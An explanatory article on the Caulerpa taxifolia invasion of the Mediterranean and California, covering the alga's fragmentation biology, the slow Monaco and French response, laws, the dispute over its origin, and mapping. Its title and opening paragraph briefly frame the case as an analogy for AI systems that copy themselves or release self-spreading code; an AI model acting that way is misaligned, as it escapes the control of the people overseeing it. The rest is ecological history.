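# Caulerpa taxifolia in the Mediterranean and California: slow and fast responses to an invasive seaweed, and what they show about self-spreading AI harms

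## What is Caulerpa taxifolia, and how does it spread?

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a light green seaweed native to tropical seas. In 1984, a cold-tolerant clone that aquaria kept for decoration appeared in the sea off Monaco. It spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean while institutions argued about it. Divers found the same strain in a lagoon at Carlsbad, California, in June 2000. Treatment began 17 days later, and the authorities declared the alga eradicated there in 2006. The comparison between the slow response and the fast one may be relevant to a newer worry, AI systems that copy themselves or release code that spreads, because their harm can also grow while people decide what to do. How relevant it is depends first on how the alga grows and travels.

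### The plant

*Caulerpa taxifolia* grows along the seabed by a runner, or stolon. Flat, feather-shaped fronds stand up from the runner and catch the light, and thin root-like holdfasts (rhizoids) anchor it to the rock, sand or mud below. Runners near Monaco averaged 50 to 80 cm long and could bear 30 to 120 fronds each, according to Meinesz and Hesse, two University of Nice biologists who surveyed the invasion early on (*Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*, 1991).

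The whole plant is a single cell, with a great many nuclei and no membranes or walls between them. Varela-Álvarez, Gómez Garreta and colleagues (2012) report in *Mediterranean Species of Caulerpa Are Polyploid with Smaller Genomes* that individuals can reach 2.8 m in length, which makes them the largest single cells known. A torn-off piece contains many nuclei and some of everything else in the cell, so it can grow into a whole plant.

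The wild species lives in warm water in the Caribbean, the Gulf of Guinea, the Red Sea, much of the Indian Ocean, the western Pacific, Hawaii, and tropical and subtropical Australia. In most of these places it is inconspicuous. When Meinesz dived at St Croix in the Virgin Islands, where botanists first collected the species, he saw scattered plants on muddy sand, outnumbered by other *Caulerpa* species. In the Red Sea and Polynesia he saw isolated plants in shaded parts of coral reefs.

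### How the aquarium strain differs

Off Monaco, the same species formed an unbroken carpet at depths of 5 to 35 m. Meinesz and Hesse compared the lengths of its fronds with published records and with Meinesz's dried specimens from the tropics, which averaged between 2 and 10 cm. In well-lit, open stands, the Mediterranean fronds were within that range, at 5 to 10 cm. In deep or crowded stands, they often passed 40 cm and reached 62 cm. Part of the difference is therefore a response to shade and crowding, so size alone is not a reliable way to identify the strain. Weeds Australia, a reference site on invasive plants, says that only genetic testing can distinguish the invasive strain from the harmless one.

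The densest stand that Meinesz and Hesse sampled, at Cap Martin near Monaco, had an estimated 8,225 fronds and 244 m of runner per square metre, scaled up from a 400 cm² sample. This is far denser than the scattered plants of the tropics, but closer to the density of *Caulerpa prolifera*, a native Mediterranean relative whose thick stands have up to 6,360 fronds per square metre. *C. taxifolia* has larger fronds, so its stands are heavier, with 235 to 612 g of dry matter per square metre compared with 87 to 223 g for *C. prolifera*. It also grows on more kinds of seabed and over a much wider range of depth.

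Cold tolerance matters most, since a tropical alga would be expected to die in a Mediterranean winter. The aquarium strain survived seven winters in a row at Monaco, in water that fell to between 11 and 13 °C. It also tolerated cold better than the local species, *C. prolifera*. In November 1990, cooling water killed the tips of every *C. prolifera* frond at a site 40 km away, while the aquarium strain showed no such damage. By late December, only about a tenth of the aquarium strain's fronds were damaged in this way.

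### From Stuttgart to Monaco

The strain's tolerance of cold came with the plants from the aquarium trade. *Caulerpa Taxifolia or Killer Alga*, a summary from the Center for Invasive Species Research at the University of California, Riverside, traces the strain to the Wilhelma Zoo in Stuttgart, where aquarium managers selected for a cold-water form in 1980, possibly from Australian stock. *Caulerpa taxifolia (M. Vahl) C. Agardh*, an entry in the Mediterranean Science Commission (CIESM) atlas of exotic marine plants, places the origin more firmly in south-eastern Australia, citing a 2001 genetic analysis. Plants from that cooler edge of the range would have tolerated some cold before any aquarium kept them.

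From Stuttgart the strain passed to other aquaria, including the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco, which stands directly above the sea. The date of that transfer is uncertain. According to Meinesz and Hesse's French summary, the museum had displayed the alga for about ten years by 1991. Their English summary and an aquarium employee's recollection put it at about fifteen years, which would mean the alga was in Monaco's tanks before the Stuttgart selection. Either someone misremembered or the museum also held an earlier stock. How the alga then got from the tanks into the sea was later disputed.

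The strain was not genetically modified, though popular accounts often say it was. Selecting means keeping and propagating the plants that do well, as gardeners do, and researchers first reported plants with inserted genes in 1983, three years after the Stuttgart date. Some accounts add that chemicals and ultraviolet light in the tanks helped to produce the strain. Even if they did, the result would be ordinary mutation followed by selection. The distinction matters somewhat in practice because the strain has wild relatives in Australia, so aquarium keepers could come upon such a strain again without a laboratory.

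### How a broken piece becomes a new colony

*Caulerpa taxifolia* spreads by fragmentation, and waves do much of the tearing. *Fragmentation As A Strategy For Caulerpa Species* (1999) measured the force needed to puncture fronds and runners, and found that fronds tear more easily. In Lake Conjola, an invaded estuary in New South Wales, Creese, Davis and Glasby (2004) counted between 4 and 260 loose fragments per square metre, with two to six times as many after storms as at other times (*Dispersal, recruitment and growth of C. taxifolia in NSW*). Plants also divide without outside force when the oldest part of a runner dies, leaving several separate plants.

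Boats create more loose fragments. For *Vectors that may transfer the weed to new locations within NSW*, Creese, Davis and Glasby (2004) drove a small motorboat over a shallow bed, and counted and weighed the fragments before and after. The number of fragments rose about tenfold and their weight fourfold, but with a single boat track and two controls, only the rise in weight was statistically significant. They also lowered anchors into the weed repeatedly, and nearly every anchor came up with pieces attached. Chain brought up more weed than rope did, mostly in pieces small enough for a boat owner to overlook.

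The 1999 fragmentation experiment tested pieces 5 to 40 mm long from three *Caulerpa* species and found that only upright parts of *C. taxifolia* longer than 10 mm recovered readily. The Riverside summary also gives 1 cm. Some sources give 4 mm, but the experiment tested no pieces that short. Creese and colleagues report that "very small" pieces of frond, runner and whole plant all regrew in their laboratory, but they don't give a minimum length. This suggests that survival becomes likely at 1 cm, but that shorter pieces may also survive.

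A loose piece must then attach itself. Ceccherelli and Cinelli (1999), in *The role of vegetative fragmentation in dispersal of the invasive alga*, measured how often this happens. They scattered 15 cm fragments, each with runner, fronds and holdfasts, off the island of Elba, along the edges of a seagrass bed that the alga had not reached. They released about 2,880 fragments in all, on three dates in each season and at two depths, and returned a month after each release.

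| Season of release | Fragments established after one month |
|---|---|
| Summer | 37% |
| Spring | 15% |
| Autumn | 6% |
| Winter | 1% |

Results varied widely from spot to spot, and on some stretches of the deeper edge all twenty pieces attached. The experiment shows that fragments can attach within a month, but not exactly how long they take. The percentages may understate success, since a piece that drifted away could have settled elsewhere. But these were large, complete fragments in a sheltered bay, and a centimetre of torn frond on an open coast would presumably attach less often.

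Once attached, the plant extends its runner. Ocean Conservancy's fact sheet *Caulerpa taxifolia* (2016) gives up to 32 mm of new runner a day and a new frond every other day in August. The Australian team tagged about fifty runners at a time along each of its transects and followed them for a year. Their highest average was 13 mm a day, in January, the southern midsummer. This need not conflict with the fact sheet's figure, which is a maximum. Growth in Lake Conjola slowed in winter but never stopped. In summer, runners at the edge of a patch, with bare seabed ahead of them, grew faster than those in the middle.

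At Cap Martin, Meinesz and Hesse staked out colonies no more than 1 m across in July 1990 and found them 2 to 3 m across in November. The colonies' area had grown at least four to nine times in four months, which corresponds to a doubling time (the time a spreading population takes to double in size) of roughly five to nine weeks during a favourable part of the year.

A patch that grows only at its edge grows proportionally more slowly as it gets larger. Widening a patch from 1 m to 2 m quadruples its area, but widening one from 10 m to 11 m adds only about a fifth. The alga's overall growth keeps compounding because fragments start new small patches, which grow quickly at first. Fragments matter most where the alga is not yet present. Within an established bed, Creese and colleagues found that runner growth adds far more weight than the arrival of loose pieces.

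### Travel over long distances

Even if a runner grew at its August rate all year, it would advance less than 12 m. Yet the book chapter *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia* puts the seaweed's expansion in the Mediterranean at roughly 50 km a year and attributes it largely to boats, fishing nets and currents. Currents do carry fragments some distance. Ceccherelli and Cinelli cite observers in a submarine who saw fragments drifting at depths of 45 to 100 m off the coast near Monaco.

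How far boats and nets can spread the seaweed depends on how long fragments survive out of water, and the sources disagree about this. In an Australian experiment, Creese and colleagues put clumps of three sizes in trays, in sun or shade, with or without wet rope on top. After an hour, every large clump was alive. After a day, the best survival was three out of four large clumps, in shade under wet rope. After three days, all the clumps were dead. An earlier Mediterranean experiment kept fragments alive for about a week in dark, humid conditions, and the Riverside summary gives a limit of ten days if the alga stays moist. The Australian trays stood in moving air, which probably explains most of the difference. A heap of wet net in a closed locker is closer to the Mediterranean conditions, and a yacht can easily reach another country within a week.

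### Reproduction without sex

Meinesz and Hesse thought at first that the alga must also be reproducing sexually, because they saw tiny plants scattered up to 10 m from the main patches and could explain them only as growth from fertilised cells that had settled nearby. Later work did not support this. Ceccherelli and Cinelli wrote in 1999 that nobody had seen the alga produce gametes (sex cells) in the Mediterranean. Ocean Conservancy says instead that the strain produces only male gametes, which would also rule out sexual reproduction. Varela-Álvarez and colleagues, citing DNA evidence, describe sexual reproduction as rare in the species and apparently absent from the Mediterranean strain.

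The colonies therefore appear to be parts of one clone. Anderson reports in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* that genetic analysis found the Californian plants identical to the Mediterranean ones. This makes removal somewhat easier, because there should be no seeds or spores in the mud, and only living pieces of the plant need to be killed.

### Why half-measures are risky and small patches go unseen

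These fragments make the alga hard to remove. Pulling up a patch by hand or dredging it breaks the fronds, and any escaped piece about a centimetre long may start another patch outside the cleared area. This risk is highest in summer. Any alga left behind also keeps growing. When the Australian researchers tested whether local animals would graze on the alga in open water, they used discs of jelly containing its extract because living fronds might have started a new population.

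Finding every piece is hard. Anderson, a US Department of Agriculture weed scientist who took part in the Californian campaign, attributes this to murky water, tidal currents, seagrass that blocks the view and small organisms that grow over the fronds and disguise them. When the Californian team hid plastic imitations on the lagoon floor, trained divers who were looking for them found between 30 and 80 per cent in a single pass, depending mainly on how clear the water was.

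Something similar may have happened in France. Meinesz and Hesse's group mapped the seabed near the Pointe de la Vieille, by Cap Martin, in May 1990 and did not find the alga. In December the site had three fairly dense patches of 1 to 3 m² and about fifteen single plants. The alga may have arrived in between, or the May survey may have missed a few small plants.

### Eradication, containment and two kinds of delay

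Eradication means removing every living piece from a defined site so that, by Anderson's criterion, none remains to re-infest it. A campaign that kills 99 per cent of the alga and stops has only suppressed the population. Containment is the more modest aim of stopping spread beyond a known site, whether or not the population there dies. New South Wales had to settle for something like this. Creese, Davis and Glasby (2004) explain in *Eradicating and preventing the spread of the invasive alga Caulerpa taxifolia* that the alga was already so widespread when officials first found it that statewide eradication was "never a realistic goal". The work focused instead on ways to clear particular spots from which it might spread.

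Detection delay is the time between the alga's arrival and the first sighting. It is usually a guess, because nobody records the arrival. Creese and colleagues caution that in several estuaries the first record may have come many years after the alga arrived. In August 1990, divers reported a colony near Toulon, 150 km from Monaco, that covered about 10 m² and had some twenty small outliers. Meinesz and Hesse judged from its size that it dated from the summer of 1988 or 1989, a detection delay of one to two years.

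Response delay is the time from the first sighting to effective action, including the time people take to recognise the threat and decide what to do. It starts when someone first sees the alga, even if that person doesn't know what it is. At Carlsbad, divers found the alga on 12 June 2000 and treatment began on 29 June, a delay of 17 days. Divers had noticed it on the east side of Cap Martin from 1987, but biologists in Nice didn't hear about it until July 1990, and those three years count as response delay.

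## What did Monaco and France do after the alga was first seen in 1984?

In 1984, an employee of the Oceanographic Museum's aquarium in Monaco noticed *Caulerpa taxifolia* growing in the sea below the building. Fifteen years later, France had banned the sale of the alga and had a five-year action plan, but it had no way to clear more than a few tens of square metres of seabed. Monaco still had no law on introduced species.

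### One square metre, 1984 to 1989

The date of the first sighting rests on one employee's memory. Biologists at the University of Nice heard the account in 1989, and Meinesz and Hesse reported it in their 1991 paper in the French conditional, which marks it as hearsay. The figure of about one square metre comes from Meinesz's later writing and from a synthesis he co-wrote, which GIS Posidonie, a marine science consortium in Marseille, produced for French officials in 2000.

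Later accounts get parts of this history wrong. In *Killer Algae*, his book about the affair, Meinesz claims only that he was the first to sound the alarm, in 1989. But the publisher's blurb says he found the patch himself in 1984 and warned biologists about it, and the Kirkus Reviews review also dates his alarm to the early 1980s. Farrar (2000), in *Green menance in a sea of red tape*, a Times Higher Education article that relies heavily on Meinesz's recollections, says a student told Meinesz that the alga had been there since 1988.

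More than one person at the museum seems to have known about the patch early on. Meinesz and Hesse wrote that the museum could have eradicated the alga at the start, but that its staff expected the first winter to kill it. That was a sensible guess about a tropical plant, but anyone could have checked it in the spring of 1985, when the alga was still alive. Apparently nobody told an outside biologist for another four years.

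The patch lay in the waters of Monaco, a sovereign state. According to GIS Posidonie, Monaco still had no legislation on introduced species in 2000, so the museum probably had no legal duty to report the alga or remove it.

Removing the one-square-metre patch might not have been enough. The museum kept the alga in many display tanks, whose water drained into the sea. Meinesz and Hesse thought it very likely that pieces of the alga had kept escaping this way since the first sighting. Divers could have cleared the patch, but the museum would also have had to filter its outflow or stop keeping the alga.

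### One hectare and two governments, 1989 to 1990

In 1989, divers from the museum told Meinesz's laboratory that a tropical *Caulerpa* was spreading below the building. Meinesz, who specialised in this group of algae, dived there in August and found about a hectare of it. He recognised the species and was alarmed by how densely it grew. He was the first person who both knew the alga was in the sea and understood why that might matter.

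Meinesz says in *Chronology of an Invasion*, a timeline he wrote for the American television series NOVA, that he took his concerns to the authorities in Monaco and France that year. Farrar reports that local authorities on both sides said the alga was outside their jurisdiction. The French had a fair case, since the only colony biologists then knew of was in Monaco's waters. Monaco's position is harder to understand, because the alga was growing at the foot of its own museum, and Farrar doesn't give its reasons. Nobody else seemed worried, and Meinesz began to wonder whether the coming winter would solve the problem after all.

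The alga had been across the border at Cap Martin since at least 1987, but the biologists in Nice didn't know. At the end of 1989, the same aquarium employee saw some at a depth of 35 m off Cap d'Ail, on the French side. Meinesz's team dived there in February 1990 and didn't find it. Farrar says that Meinesz found the alga in French waters that spring and reported it immediately. According to the 1991 paper, however, sport divers reported it to the team in July, after the team had asked diving clubs to look out for it. If Farrar is right, French officials had a few months' more warning than the paper implies.

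On 25 July 1990, Meinesz's team confirmed the divers' report of the alga at the tip of Cap Martin. On the cape's eastern side, it formed an almost continuous band more than 800 m long. Cap Martin is in France, so the French could no longer treat the alga as Monaco's problem. Meinesz wrote to the French authorities for the first time, a first newspaper article appeared, and the museum's management played down the danger in the press. By September, when his team confirmed the small colony near Toulon, the alga covered about 3 ha at Monaco and Cap Martin.

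### Thirty hectares and four commissions, 1991 to 1992

Meinesz took his case to Paris in April 1991. He told Farrar that an official there called the alga strange but said her ministry had many other problems. No law required her to act, and there was no budget for doing so.

By his own chronology, the file Meinesz gave the environment ministry and the state secretariat for the sea at that meeting was a list of studies that the government should urgently undertake. He and Hesse were about to publish their view that eradication already seemed futile, because the alga was growing over several hectares and had turned up 150 km away. This matters to the question of who delayed, because the official in Paris turned down a research programme at a time when nobody had yet offered her a plan for removing the alga.

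In the same month, the museum's director told the press that the alga had not come from Monaco, and he spoke of its benefits. In May, Meinesz approached IFREMER, the French state institute for marine research, without result. According to his chronology, IFREMER and the museum's management were playing down the problem in July.

*Spread of the introduced tropical green alga Caulerpa taxifolia in northern Mediterranean* (Meinesz, de Vaugelas and Hesse, 1993) reported that the alga covered 30 ha of shore around Monaco by late 1991. It had also appeared at Agay, Le Lavandou and, 370 km to the west, Saint-Cyprien near the Spanish border. In December, scientists from Nice, Marseille, Pisa and Trento met and called for eradication. This went further than Meinesz and Hesse had thought realistic seven months earlier, when there was much less of the alga to remove.

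Press coverage that month was alarming. *Fast-Growing Seaweed Moves In on the French Riviera*, a Los Angeles Times report (18 December 1991), gave the area as nearly 75 acres, the same 30 ha. Meinesz compared the spread to cancer, and Charles-François Boudouresque of Marseille warned of an ecological disaster. The reporter added that the weed wiped out other marine life wherever it grew, which was an exaggeration. GIS Posidonie later corrected the belief that no fish lived among the alga.

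According to Farrar, the authorities might still have contained the invasion at this point by banning anchoring along the 2 km of contaminated coast. This was probably too hopeful, because a ban would have stopped boats from carrying pieces out of the densest beds but done nothing about the colonies already growing at Toulon, Agay and Saint-Cyprien.

Between February and October 1992, officials set up four commissions, and four French ministers visited the coast. Meinesz records that none of this led to a decision to control the alga. In December, the European Union agreed to fund what Meinesz calls the first research programme on the problem, with 125 researchers in 25 laboratories. By then the alga had invaded at least 28 sites between Menton and Toulon, and more than 400 ha were infested to some degree.

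The public information campaign was one part of the response that worked well. From 1991, the scientists and their partners distributed more than 200,000 leaflets, posters and videos a year, in eight languages, asking boat owners, fishers and divers to report the alga and avoid spreading it. GIS Posidonie credits people who had seen this material with finding 99% of the colonies known by 2000. More than 70% of the new colonies they reported were smaller than 20 m². France therefore had a good system for finding the alga while it was in small patches, but no team whose job was to remove them.

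The areas show roughly how much the alga spread during each delay. It grew from 1 m² to 1 ha between 1984 and 1989, a ten-thousandfold increase, with an average doubling time of about four and a half months. Disputes between governments or scientists did not cause this first delay, because nobody outside the museum had recognised the threat. The easiest chance to eradicate the alga had therefore passed before the public argument began. The known area then roughly tripled in the year when authorities disclaimed jurisdiction, and grew another tenfold in the following year of denials and unanswered requests. Some of this later increase came from more people looking for the alga.

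### How far to rely on Meinesz

Most of this history comes from Meinesz, who took part in it. He co-wrote the 1991 and 1993 papers, the NOVA chronology and the GIS Posidonie synthesis, and Farrar's article is largely Meinesz's story. Agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

In the preface to *Killer Algae*, Meinesz (1999) admits to a personal tone and calls some of the conduct he met with deplorable. He blames the failure on decision-makers' contempt for biodiversity, the decline of natural history as a science, and changes in how scientists communicate. His chapter titles include "The stakeholders squabble, and the alga spreads". Kirkus Reviews found the book "exhausting but gripping".

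His dates are mostly reliable. The chronology dates the journal's acceptance of the 1991 paper to February, but the paper itself lists 14 March as its submission date and 3 May as its acceptance date. The book puts Cap Martin 5 km from Monaco, while both papers put it at 3 km. These errors are minor, but a more important one is that the book's preface and the chronology both date the alga's arrival in France to 1990, although his own papers record it at Cap Martin from 1987. A reader of the popular versions would miss the gap between the alga's arrival in France and the warning.

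The museum's position is harder to establish because its statements are known mostly through its opponents' accounts. Its management was wrong about where the alga came from, but its doubts about how much harm the alga would do were more reasonable, and some scientists with no connection to Monaco shared them.

### Early attempts at removal

Ocean Conservancy mentions a few failed attempts to remove the alga at the beginning of the invasion, and Farrar describes a series of piecemeal efforts, some involving the French and Spanish navies. Neither gives dates or areas. Methods tried or proposed included pulling the alga up by hand, sucking it up with pumps, freezing it with dry ice, boiling it with hot-water jets or underwater welding gear, and poisoning it with bleach or with copper and aluminium salts.

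The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Workshop on Invasive Caulerpa Species in the Mediterranean* (1998) gives the best account of why these efforts disappointed. Gravez, a specialist from GIS Posidonie, told the workshop that pumps and the other available techniques could treat only a few square metres of seabed. The alga always came back, so divers had to keep returning to each treated site. Farrar adds that there was no overall strategy, so a cleared spot usually had untreated alga nearby that could reinvade it.

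Repeated removal could keep the alga in check. In the Balearic Islands, where the alga appeared in 1992, teams removed it by hand and with suction pumps, and found the pumps at least twice as effective. Grau, who reported on the islands, was not optimistic, but he said that the programme had confined the alga to two areas at a cost of about 10 million pesetas (€60,000) a year. At Port-Cros, a French national park, divers removed new growth as they found it. GIS Posidonie describes such operations as successes, while Farrar says that they all ultimately failed. They can both be right, because GIS Posidonie judged the operations as attempts to slow the alga and Farrar judged them as attempts to eradicate it.

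Better control methods developed slowly. In 1998, researchers were still testing opaque plastic sheets, salt and copper treatments. An expert commission of the French environment ministry did not give its opinion on the environmental risk of copper until June 2001, ten years after Meinesz's visit to Paris.

### Legal measures and money

Governments found it easier to regulate the sale of the alga than to remove it from the sea. Several levels of government introduced measures in the 1990s.

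| Date | Measure | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Catalan ban | Prohibits the use of the alga in aquaria |
| 4 March 1993 | French order | Prohibits selling, buying, using or discarding the alga at sea; collecting or transporting it requires the prefect's permission |
| 2 February 1995 | Barnier law, France | Sets the first general French rules on releasing non-native species |
| 24 March 1995 | Recommendation 45 under the Bern Convention on European wildlife | Asks states to eradicate the alga where still possible, then control regrowth, with protected areas first |
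| June 1995 | Protocol to the Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean | Commits states to regulate introductions and try to eradicate harmful species |
| 1998 | French interministerial plan | Provides 5 million francs (about €760,000) over five years for research, monitoring, prevention and control methods |

France had no law on introduced species when the alga arrived. But the 1993 order was based on a nature protection law from 1976, so the government apparently had the power to act all along and lacked only an obligation to do so. The order covered only future releases from aquaria, not the alga already in the sea. Enforcement was also weak. GIS Posidonie found that many aquarium shops were still selling the species in 2000.

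The rule on collecting and transporting the alga made sense because it grows from broken pieces, and well-meaning amateurs could easily spread it further. It also meant that anyone who wanted to clear a patch had to ask the prefect first. Prefects in the Var, the coastal department around Toulon, used their own powers to forbid anchoring or boat traffic in three colonised areas.

In December 1994, at the end of the first European research programme, scientists meeting in Barcelona called for a stronger response. Their joint text, the Barcelona Appeal, called the alga a major risk to the coastal ecosystems of the Mediterranean. They wrote that researchers had done their part by alerting the authorities, and that governments should now apply the precautionary principle and agree on an international strategy. This principle, from the 1992 Rio conference, holds that uncertainty is no excuse for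 postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. By the time of the appeal, the alga had reached Sicily and Croatia. The recommendation made under the Bern Convention the following spring referred to eradication only "where still possible".

### Did the alga come from the Red Sea?

A year after the Barcelona Appeal, the dispute over the alga's origin moved from newspapers to a scientific journal. Chisholm and Jaubert in Monaco, with Giaccone of the University of Catania, argued in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences that *C. taxifolia* could have come from the Red Sea by natural means. The best-documented summary of their case is by their opponents, Meinesz and Boudouresque (1996), in *On the origin of Caulerpa taxifolia in the Mediterranean Sea*. The Monaco researchers claimed that a seaweed in Sicily, which they identified as the related species *Caulerpa mexicana*,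 had "metamorphosed" into *C. taxifolia*, citing chemical analyses and the known distribution of the species.

The idea had some basis. *C. taxifolia* grows in the Red Sea, and many species have entered the Mediterranean from there through the Suez Canal. Meinesz and Hesse had themselves listed three tropical species of *Caulerpa*, including *C. mexicana*, in the southern and eastern Mediterranean. They noted that botanists had long debated whether these came through the canal or survived from an older tropical flora. Some earlier botanists had treated *C. taxifolia* and *C. mexicana* as a single species, so a plant that seemed to change from one into the other could have been a real puzzle.

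Meinesz and Boudouresque replied that the Sicilian plant had been *C. taxifolia* from the start. They argued that the supposed metamorphosis was an ordinary seasonal change in the shape of the fronds, and that the measurements of caulerpenyne, the alga's main toxin, most probably contained several errors. They also pointed out that the alga first appeared in front of a building that displayed it, and that in 1995 more than 90% of the colonised area was still within 10 km of that spot. Using records of the spread and a computer simulation of colony growth, they estimated when the alga had arrived at each of 26 localities, and found that it had spread from the north of the western Mediterranean towards the south. A migrant from the Suez Canal should have appeared first in the south-east, but nobody reported the alga from the sea's southern shore until 2000, when it was found in Tunisia.

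Genetic evidence then settled most of the question. In October 1998, a Swiss team (Jousson and colleagues) published a comparison of DNA from plants in aquaria, Mediterranean colonies and tropical seas. The aquarium and Mediterranean plants were identical, and the tropical ones differed from them. In November 2000, Jousson and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a larger collection from around the world. They found that the Californian plants belonged to the same clone and that the strain's closest wild relatives were in Moreton Bay, near Brisbane in Australia. Interim findings in 2001 from a research programme funded by the French environment ministry were also consistent with a common origin for the Mediterranean strain and one from Brisbane.

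These studies rule out a separate natural migration from the Red Sea, because wild Red Sea plants would not share the exact genetic type of plants in European tanks. They can't show which tank the alga came from, since many aquaria kept the same clone. The evidence against the museum is that it grew the alga, let its water run into the sea, and stood directly above the first known patch. How the alga got out remains uncertain. *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia* attributes the release to tank cleaning in 1984, while the Global Invasive Species Database attributes it to waste water. Meinesz and Hesse said only that a release from the museum was very likely.

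The museum was probably the source of the first colony, but other aquarium owners may have started some of the later ones. In 1992, divers at Les Lecques, between Toulon and Marseille, found the alga growing on dead tropical corals, which strongly suggests that somebody had emptied a tank into the harbour. One of the two Balearic colonies lay behind a barrier that kept boats out in summer, and Grau suspected an aquarium there as well.

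The alga's origin had little bearing on whether to remove it, since a species from the Red Sea could have smothered the same seabed. But a natural arrival would have relieved the museum of responsibility and made it easier to argue for leaving the alga alone. Meinesz blames this controversy for using up the time when containment might have worked. The dates only partly support him. The museum's denials in the press in 1990 and 1991 may well have discouraged officials from acting while the alga covered a few hectares. The Red Sea article appeared in late 1995, when the alga had already invaded dozens of sites, so at most it kept France from slowing the spread.

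### From the Academy of Sciences to parliament, 1997 to 1999

In March 1997, the French Academy of Sciences held a workshop of 50 specialists to try to resolve the scientific quarrel. According to Meinesz, the workshop reached ambiguous conclusions about the alga's origin and danger but firmly recommended preventing its spread. In September, researchers meeting in Marseille asked the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, for a control strategy. In December, Giran (1997), a deputy from the Var, submitted a parliamentary question, *Question orale n° 59*, asking the environment minister what resources she meant to commit. He withdrew it six days later.

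International discussion had been just as slow. In July 1996, the states that had signed the Barcelona Convention approved a scientific workshop, which met at Heraklion in Crete in March 1998. Fifty-three scientists attended, and 19 countries nominated representatives. The organisers included members of both camps, with Boudouresque and Giaccone as vice-presidents and Meinesz as rapporteur. A UN official opened the meeting by asking participants to discuss scientific rather than political issues.

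They disagreed on some points. Rodríguez-Prieto had presented the evidence of harm, but Giaccone said that Italian research had reached very different conclusions about the alga's effect on biodiversity. Rodríguez-Prieto answered that studies with different methods were hard to compare and that only quantitative data could measure real changes. Dini, who had studied the alga off Elba, agreed that it was drastically changing the north-western Mediterranean. But he saw signs that the bacterial communities were adapting, and forecast that the alga would eventually reach a balance with the rest of the ecosystem.

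Meinesz told the meeting that governments had to choose. If the alga was a natural phenomenon, perhaps even a beneficial one, they should leave it alone. If it was a major risk, as he said most scientists believed, they should pass the laws and take the control measures that researchers had been requesting since 1991. But a government could also accept that the alga was harmful and doubt that it had any workable way of stopping it. The participants adopted eleven recommendations, including a ban on all *Caulerpa* species in aquaria except the native *C. prolifera*. Meinesz says they agreed unanimously that the alga was a major threat. Given what Giaccone and Dini had said, they probably agreed more on the need for a strategy than on the size of the harm.

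The French government adopted its interministerial plan the next month, fourteen years after the first sighting. The environment ministry was to put 3 million of the 5 million francs into research. The plan aimed to assess the risks, forecast the spread and develop techniques that might be useful if France later decided to fight the alga.

In January 1999, Aschieri, a deputy from the Alpes-Maritimes, used a question in the National Assembly (*Question au Gouvernement n° 1072*) to accuse the French administration of inertia. He complained that the museum in Monaco kept repeating that nobody knew how ecosystems with *C. taxifolia* would age, and asked how long France intended to watch them age. He and three colleagues had just introduced a bill (*proposition de loi*). Meinesz's chronology describes a motion that month for an inquiry into the controversy and the government's slow response, but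 Aschieri doesn't mention an inquiry in the official record.

The environment minister, Dominique Voynet, acknowledged fierce disputes about the alga's origin, extent and effects, and accepted that genetic work had confirmed its link with the museum. She said that her ministry had supported much research and that the European Union had committed 11 million francs. But pulling up the alga or covering it with copper-treated plastic had so far only delayed it, and only over a few tens of square metres. France had signed the 1995 protocol and was still ratifying it.

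In December 2000, Aschieri asked the government in *Question écrite n° 55591* to establish who was responsible. The ministry replied a year later that the alga was not the "killer" of the headlines, that nobody could predict its long-term effects, and that the authorities could not stop it across the Mediterranean. It compared removing it locally to weeding the same garden plot for ever. The ministry declined to investigate who was responsible because, it said, this would only revive the disputes that had long weakened the handling of the case.

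## How far did the alga spread in the Mediterranean, how much harm did it do, and why did it decline?

In December 2001, when the French environment ministry ruled out stopping the alga across the Mediterranean, the latest maps showed it on about 13,000 hectares of seabed in six countries. Within a few years it began to thin out along much of the coast, and by 2013 it had almost disappeared from the Italian Riviera. Governments did little to cause the decline, and biologists still can't explain it with confidence.

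### What the maps measured

The alga covered only part of those 13,000 hectares, and in many places a very small part. *Standardization proposal for the mapping of Caulerpa taxifolia expansion in the Mediterranean* (De Vaugelas, Meinesz and colleagues, 1999) defines three kinds of area so that teams in different countries could make comparable maps. Two of these are the covered area, which is the seabed under the alga, and the affected area, which is a convex polygon drawn around the outermost colonies at a site, including the bare seabed between them. In the paper's worked example, five colonies cover 135 m² and the polygon around them measures 431 m².

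Divers can measure a site in less detail as it grows. While the alga covers less than 1,000 m², usually for the first three or four years, they can map each colony. Beyond that they can only trace the polygon, and once the polygon passes 10 ha even this takes too long. Mappers then estimate a third kind of area, the "concerned" area, from scattered sightings, many of them by fishers and recreational divers. They may extend this area from one cape to the next, and they include the whole depth band in which anyone has found the alga, so a single piece at 25 m adds all the seabed between 20 and 30 m.

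Each country's total is the sum of the affected areas of its smaller sites and the concerned areas of its larger ones. The larger sites account for most of the hectares, so the totals depend mainly on concerned area, the roughest of the three measures.

The gap between affected and covered area can be far wider than in the worked example. In the early 2000s, the bay of Port-Man on the island of Port-Cros had up to a hundred colonies scattered over one hectare, which together covered a few tens of square metres (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, 2016, *Définition d’une politique et d’une stratégie globale de gestion concertées du chlorobionte*). The affected area was more than a hundred times the covered area. At Cap Martin in 1990, where the alga grew in an almost continuous band, the two areas would have been close in size.

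| Date | Affected or concerned area | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,300 ha | Two large zones around Monaco and Menton only |
| End of 1994 | about 1,500 ha | The figure usually quoted for the whole Mediterranean |
| End of 1997 | about 4,600 ha | Spain, France, Monaco, Italy and Croatia |
| End of 2000 | about 13,100 ha | The same five and Tunisia, in 103 separate areas along 191 km of coast |
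| 2010 survey report | 16,000 to 17,000 ha | The same six and Turkey, with about 8,600 ha in France |

The 1993 figure includes all the seabed down to 50 m along two stretches of coast. The usual figure for 1994 is plausible in comparison, but only as a rough total. Some of the later increase in the figures must also come from better searching, because the public information campaign produced reports from places scientists had never surveyed.

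The last row is uncertain for another reason. *Deux décennies d'amélioration des techniques de recherche et de contrôle du Chlorobionte* (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, 2013) gives more than 17,000 ha, while their 2016 paper gives at least 16,000 ha and cites the same report by Meinesz's group. Both totals probably include seabed that the alga had already left, because about half of the area lay outside France, much of it presumably in Liguria, the Italian region next to the French border, where very little alga remained by then.

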